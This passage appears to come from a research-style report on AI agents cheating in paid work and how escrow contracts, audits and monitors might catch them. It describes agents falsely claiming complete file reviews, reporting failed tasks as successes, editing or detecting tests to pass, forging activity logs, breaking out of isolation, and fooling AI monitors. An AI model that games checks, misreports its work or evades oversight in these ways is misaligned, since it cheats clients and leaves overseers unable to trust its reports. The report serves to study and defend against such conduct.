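| Overstated report | It looks up 900 prices, guesses the rest and reports 1,000 lookups | A record of the lookups that it can't edit |
| Work shaped to the test | It learns that audits cover only the first 50 rows, and looks up only those | Auditing rows that it can't predict |
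| Interference | It alters the lookup log or the program that checks the file | Keeping both out of its reach |

Researchers can tell these cases apart more easily than a client can, because they can record everything an agent does during a job.

### Reports of work that nobody did

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review collections of files and compared each final report with the record of what the model had read. The five jobs included a security audit of a billing service and a decision on whether a payments service was ready to ship. The files were short enough for each model to read all at once, and nobody told the models to cut corners. A file counted as read if the model saw a single line that appeared in no other file. Even so, the models left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140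 runs.

| Model | Read part of every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two of the five jobs) | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

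A client that relies on the report is misled in the last two columns, which cover 55 percent of the runs. The false claims also hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and models that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for models that had read part of every file.

In another experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to hand parts of the review to helper agents. The models then more often read every file, but they still hid the gap in 83 to 100 percent of the reviews that remained incomplete. Agents that subcontract work may pose the same risk. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its own safety report on Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on its helpers' claims without verifying them.

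The rates are probably higher than in everyday work, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour and the researchers made the jobs more demanding. But looking up prices from 1,000 suppliers is tedious in much the same way.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, in which a database showed whether the agent had changed a booking or issued a refund. The agents failed 1,730 times. They reported success in 45 percent of the failures on airline tasks and 47 percent on retail tasks, but in only 3 percent on telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that agents make fewer false reports when the other side can check, although the telecom tasks may have differed in other ways. Because the agents usually succeeded, false reports were a small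 share of all reports of success, about 7 percent if every successful agent also reported success.

In the price job, a client that never checks comes out ahead as long as fewer than about 38 percent of files are invented. It would still come out ahead at the rate of false reports Advani found, but not at the rate in the file reviews if every hidden gap made the work worthless.

A report can mislead without containing a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new training method. Sol achieved 15 percent of the improvement of a recent human method, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that a lucky result would look like progress. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for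 better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, which would make it hard for a client to prove a breach.

Checking only the finished product can miss such omissions. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers by AI agents, and that the results show the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

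### Passing the test by other means

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the automatic tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. If the correct answer was 2, the test might require 3. They told the models to follow the instructions and to stop if a test was wrong, so a model could pass only by cheating. When one test was altered, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the realistic tasks, which involved code spread over many files, but only 2.9 percent of the short, self-contained ones. Some models edited the tests despite an explicit ban. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the answer it required.

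Cheating is also common when an honest solution exists. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports on 22 models that attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security firm Dreadnode. When they weren't warned against cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. An escrow that paid for every pass would have paid for many tasks on which the models had cheated.

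METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made the model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates the length of software task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR evaluated with the same software.

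Tampering with records is the most serious kind of interference for a settlement procedure, because an evaluator would use those records to catch the other kinds. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were meant to run in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a test. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR investigation that found clear evidence of faked actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 activity records, which the agents expected a grader to inspect. The incident shows that agents can forge their own logs without being asked to, but one extreme case can't establish how often this happens in ordinary jobs.

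### What changes the rate

The table shows how several changes affected cheating. The last row comes from Kouremetis and the others from Zhong and colleagues.

| Change | Models | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short coding tasks | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, realistic coding tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and flag a faulty task | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
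| An option to stop and flag a faulty task | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several | Average of all models tested | 38% | 33% |
| A detailed ban, with automatic failure for cheating | 22 models | 33% | 8.5% |

Instructions not to cheat are easy to add but unreliable. In Kouremetis's test, the strictest prompt increased cheating in four models, and some cheating shifted from searching for published answers to probing the test system. Rogero reproduces an earlier METR result in which a model cheated 80 percent of the time, whether or not the prompt included "Please do not cheat". When the prompt told it to use only the methods the designer likely intended, the rate was 95 percent. Confusion about what people wanted doesn't explain the cheating, since METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the models disavowed such strategies when asked.

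Giving the model an acceptable way to report failure worked much better for the two OpenAI models in the table than for Claude Opus 4.1.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting them read the tests but not edit them avoided most of that loss and stopped one kind of cheating. A client in the price job can get most of both benefits by publishing the audit rules and keeping secret only which rows it will check, since an honest provider doesn't need to know the rows in advance.

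Monitoring works better on simple tasks. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, AI monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on short tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on realistic ones, where some monitors accepted a plausible excuse. Advani's AI judges did little better than guessing at telling false reports of success from true ones, because confident closing messages misled them. A simple program that counted words and phrases did better, though a provider that knew about it could change the wording of its reports.

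Those judges were older models, and checkers have improved quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured the share of known errors that AI checkers found in policy research papers. That share rose from about 30 percent to 99 percent in 18 months, with the best result on papers that contained a single error. But even a perfect checker couldn't tell from a plausible price file whether the provider had visited the suppliers.

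Training can reduce cheating or make it worse. OpenAI gave its o3 model impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, according to Smyth and colleagues, yet the later GPT-5.6 models still hid what was missing in 94 percent of the reviews they left incomplete. Rogero warns that penalising models for reasoning openly about cheating may lead them to hide the reasoning and keep cheating. Inoculation prompting has had more success. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the test is allowed, so that exploiting it doesn't teach the model to disobey instructions. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and it has known gaps.

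### Whether cheating is becoming less common

Until the summer of 2026, cheating by agents showed no clear decline. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, while OpenAI's models improved less. Rogero compared several studies and found mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. Smyth and colleagues found that the more capable Claude and GPT models were no more honest about incomplete reviews than the less capable ones.

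In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The rates above mostly come from earlier models, so they may overstate the current problem. However, METR warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misconduct could mean that models had learned to avoid detection. A client would want the fall confirmed in tests like Smyth and colleagues', which compare reports with complete records.

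### From gaming tests to gaming contracts

An escrow that pays when a file passes a visible check resembles a training reward, because payment depends on the check and only indirectly on the work. The resemblance is stronger if the provider's owner keeps whichever version of its agent earns the most. Suppose the client audits one job in ten, checks five random rows and refuses to pay if any row is invented. A version that invents 100 of the 1,000 rows saves 5.50 dollars a job. An audit catches it 41 percent of the time, so it loses an average of 4.10 dollars a job in fees and still earns 1.40 dollars more than an honest version. Over many jobs, the owner would select the cheating version without asking for it or knowing that it cheats.

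A provider can also make many attempts before it delivers, much as Fable 5 and Sol reran their experiments.

Coding tests are a limited comparison because no customer loses money when a model cheats on a practice test, and the model may treat it as a puzzle. But in METR's 2025 experiment, the model cheated 70 percent of the time even when the prompt said that its work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. Some of what counts as cheating on a test would also be good service in a trade. For example, a client that wants working software may be happy with a copied fix. Rogero cites a review by the software company Cursor, in which an AI auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known fix in 63 percent of its successful solutions to a set of coding tasks.

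A badly written contract can create an impossible test in practice. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 suppliers have closed. If the escrow pays only for a complete file, an honest provider gets nothing, and one that invents 30 rows gets 100 dollars. If the client instead pays 10 cents for each price found and accepts rows marked "not found", the honest provider gets 97 dollars, and inventing the missing rows brings in only 3 dollars more. The client still needs audits, but the provider now has an acceptable way to report failure.

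Repeat business should discourage cheating too, and models in the catering simulation broke fewer contracts when they expected to meet the same partner again. But the models in the file reviews misreported their work without any payment at stake, so a penalty may not change what such an agent writes. An owner that keeps losing bonds still has a reason to switch models or compare the agent's report with its activity record before delivery.

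The finding on overstated reports is the most likely to carry over to trade, because reviewing files is an ordinary job that a client might buy. The rates of test-tampering are harder to apply because they depend heavily on how the researchers built the test and how much of it the agent could access.

An experiment with real payments would provide much better evidence. Researchers could set up websites for 1,000 fictitious suppliers and record every visit to see exactly which prices a provider had looked up. They would hire agents with outside owners through a working escrow and vary the audit rate, the payment for admitted gaps and the prospect of further jobs. Each set of conditions would need about 350 jobs to distinguish a 40 percent rate of invented files from a 30 percent rate. Those jobs would cost $35,000 at $100 each or $350 at $1 each, though agents and their owners might behave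 differently when so little is at stake.

Sun and colleagues' staged escrow tests and the trades in real goods in Anthropic's Project Deal each cover only part of this design.
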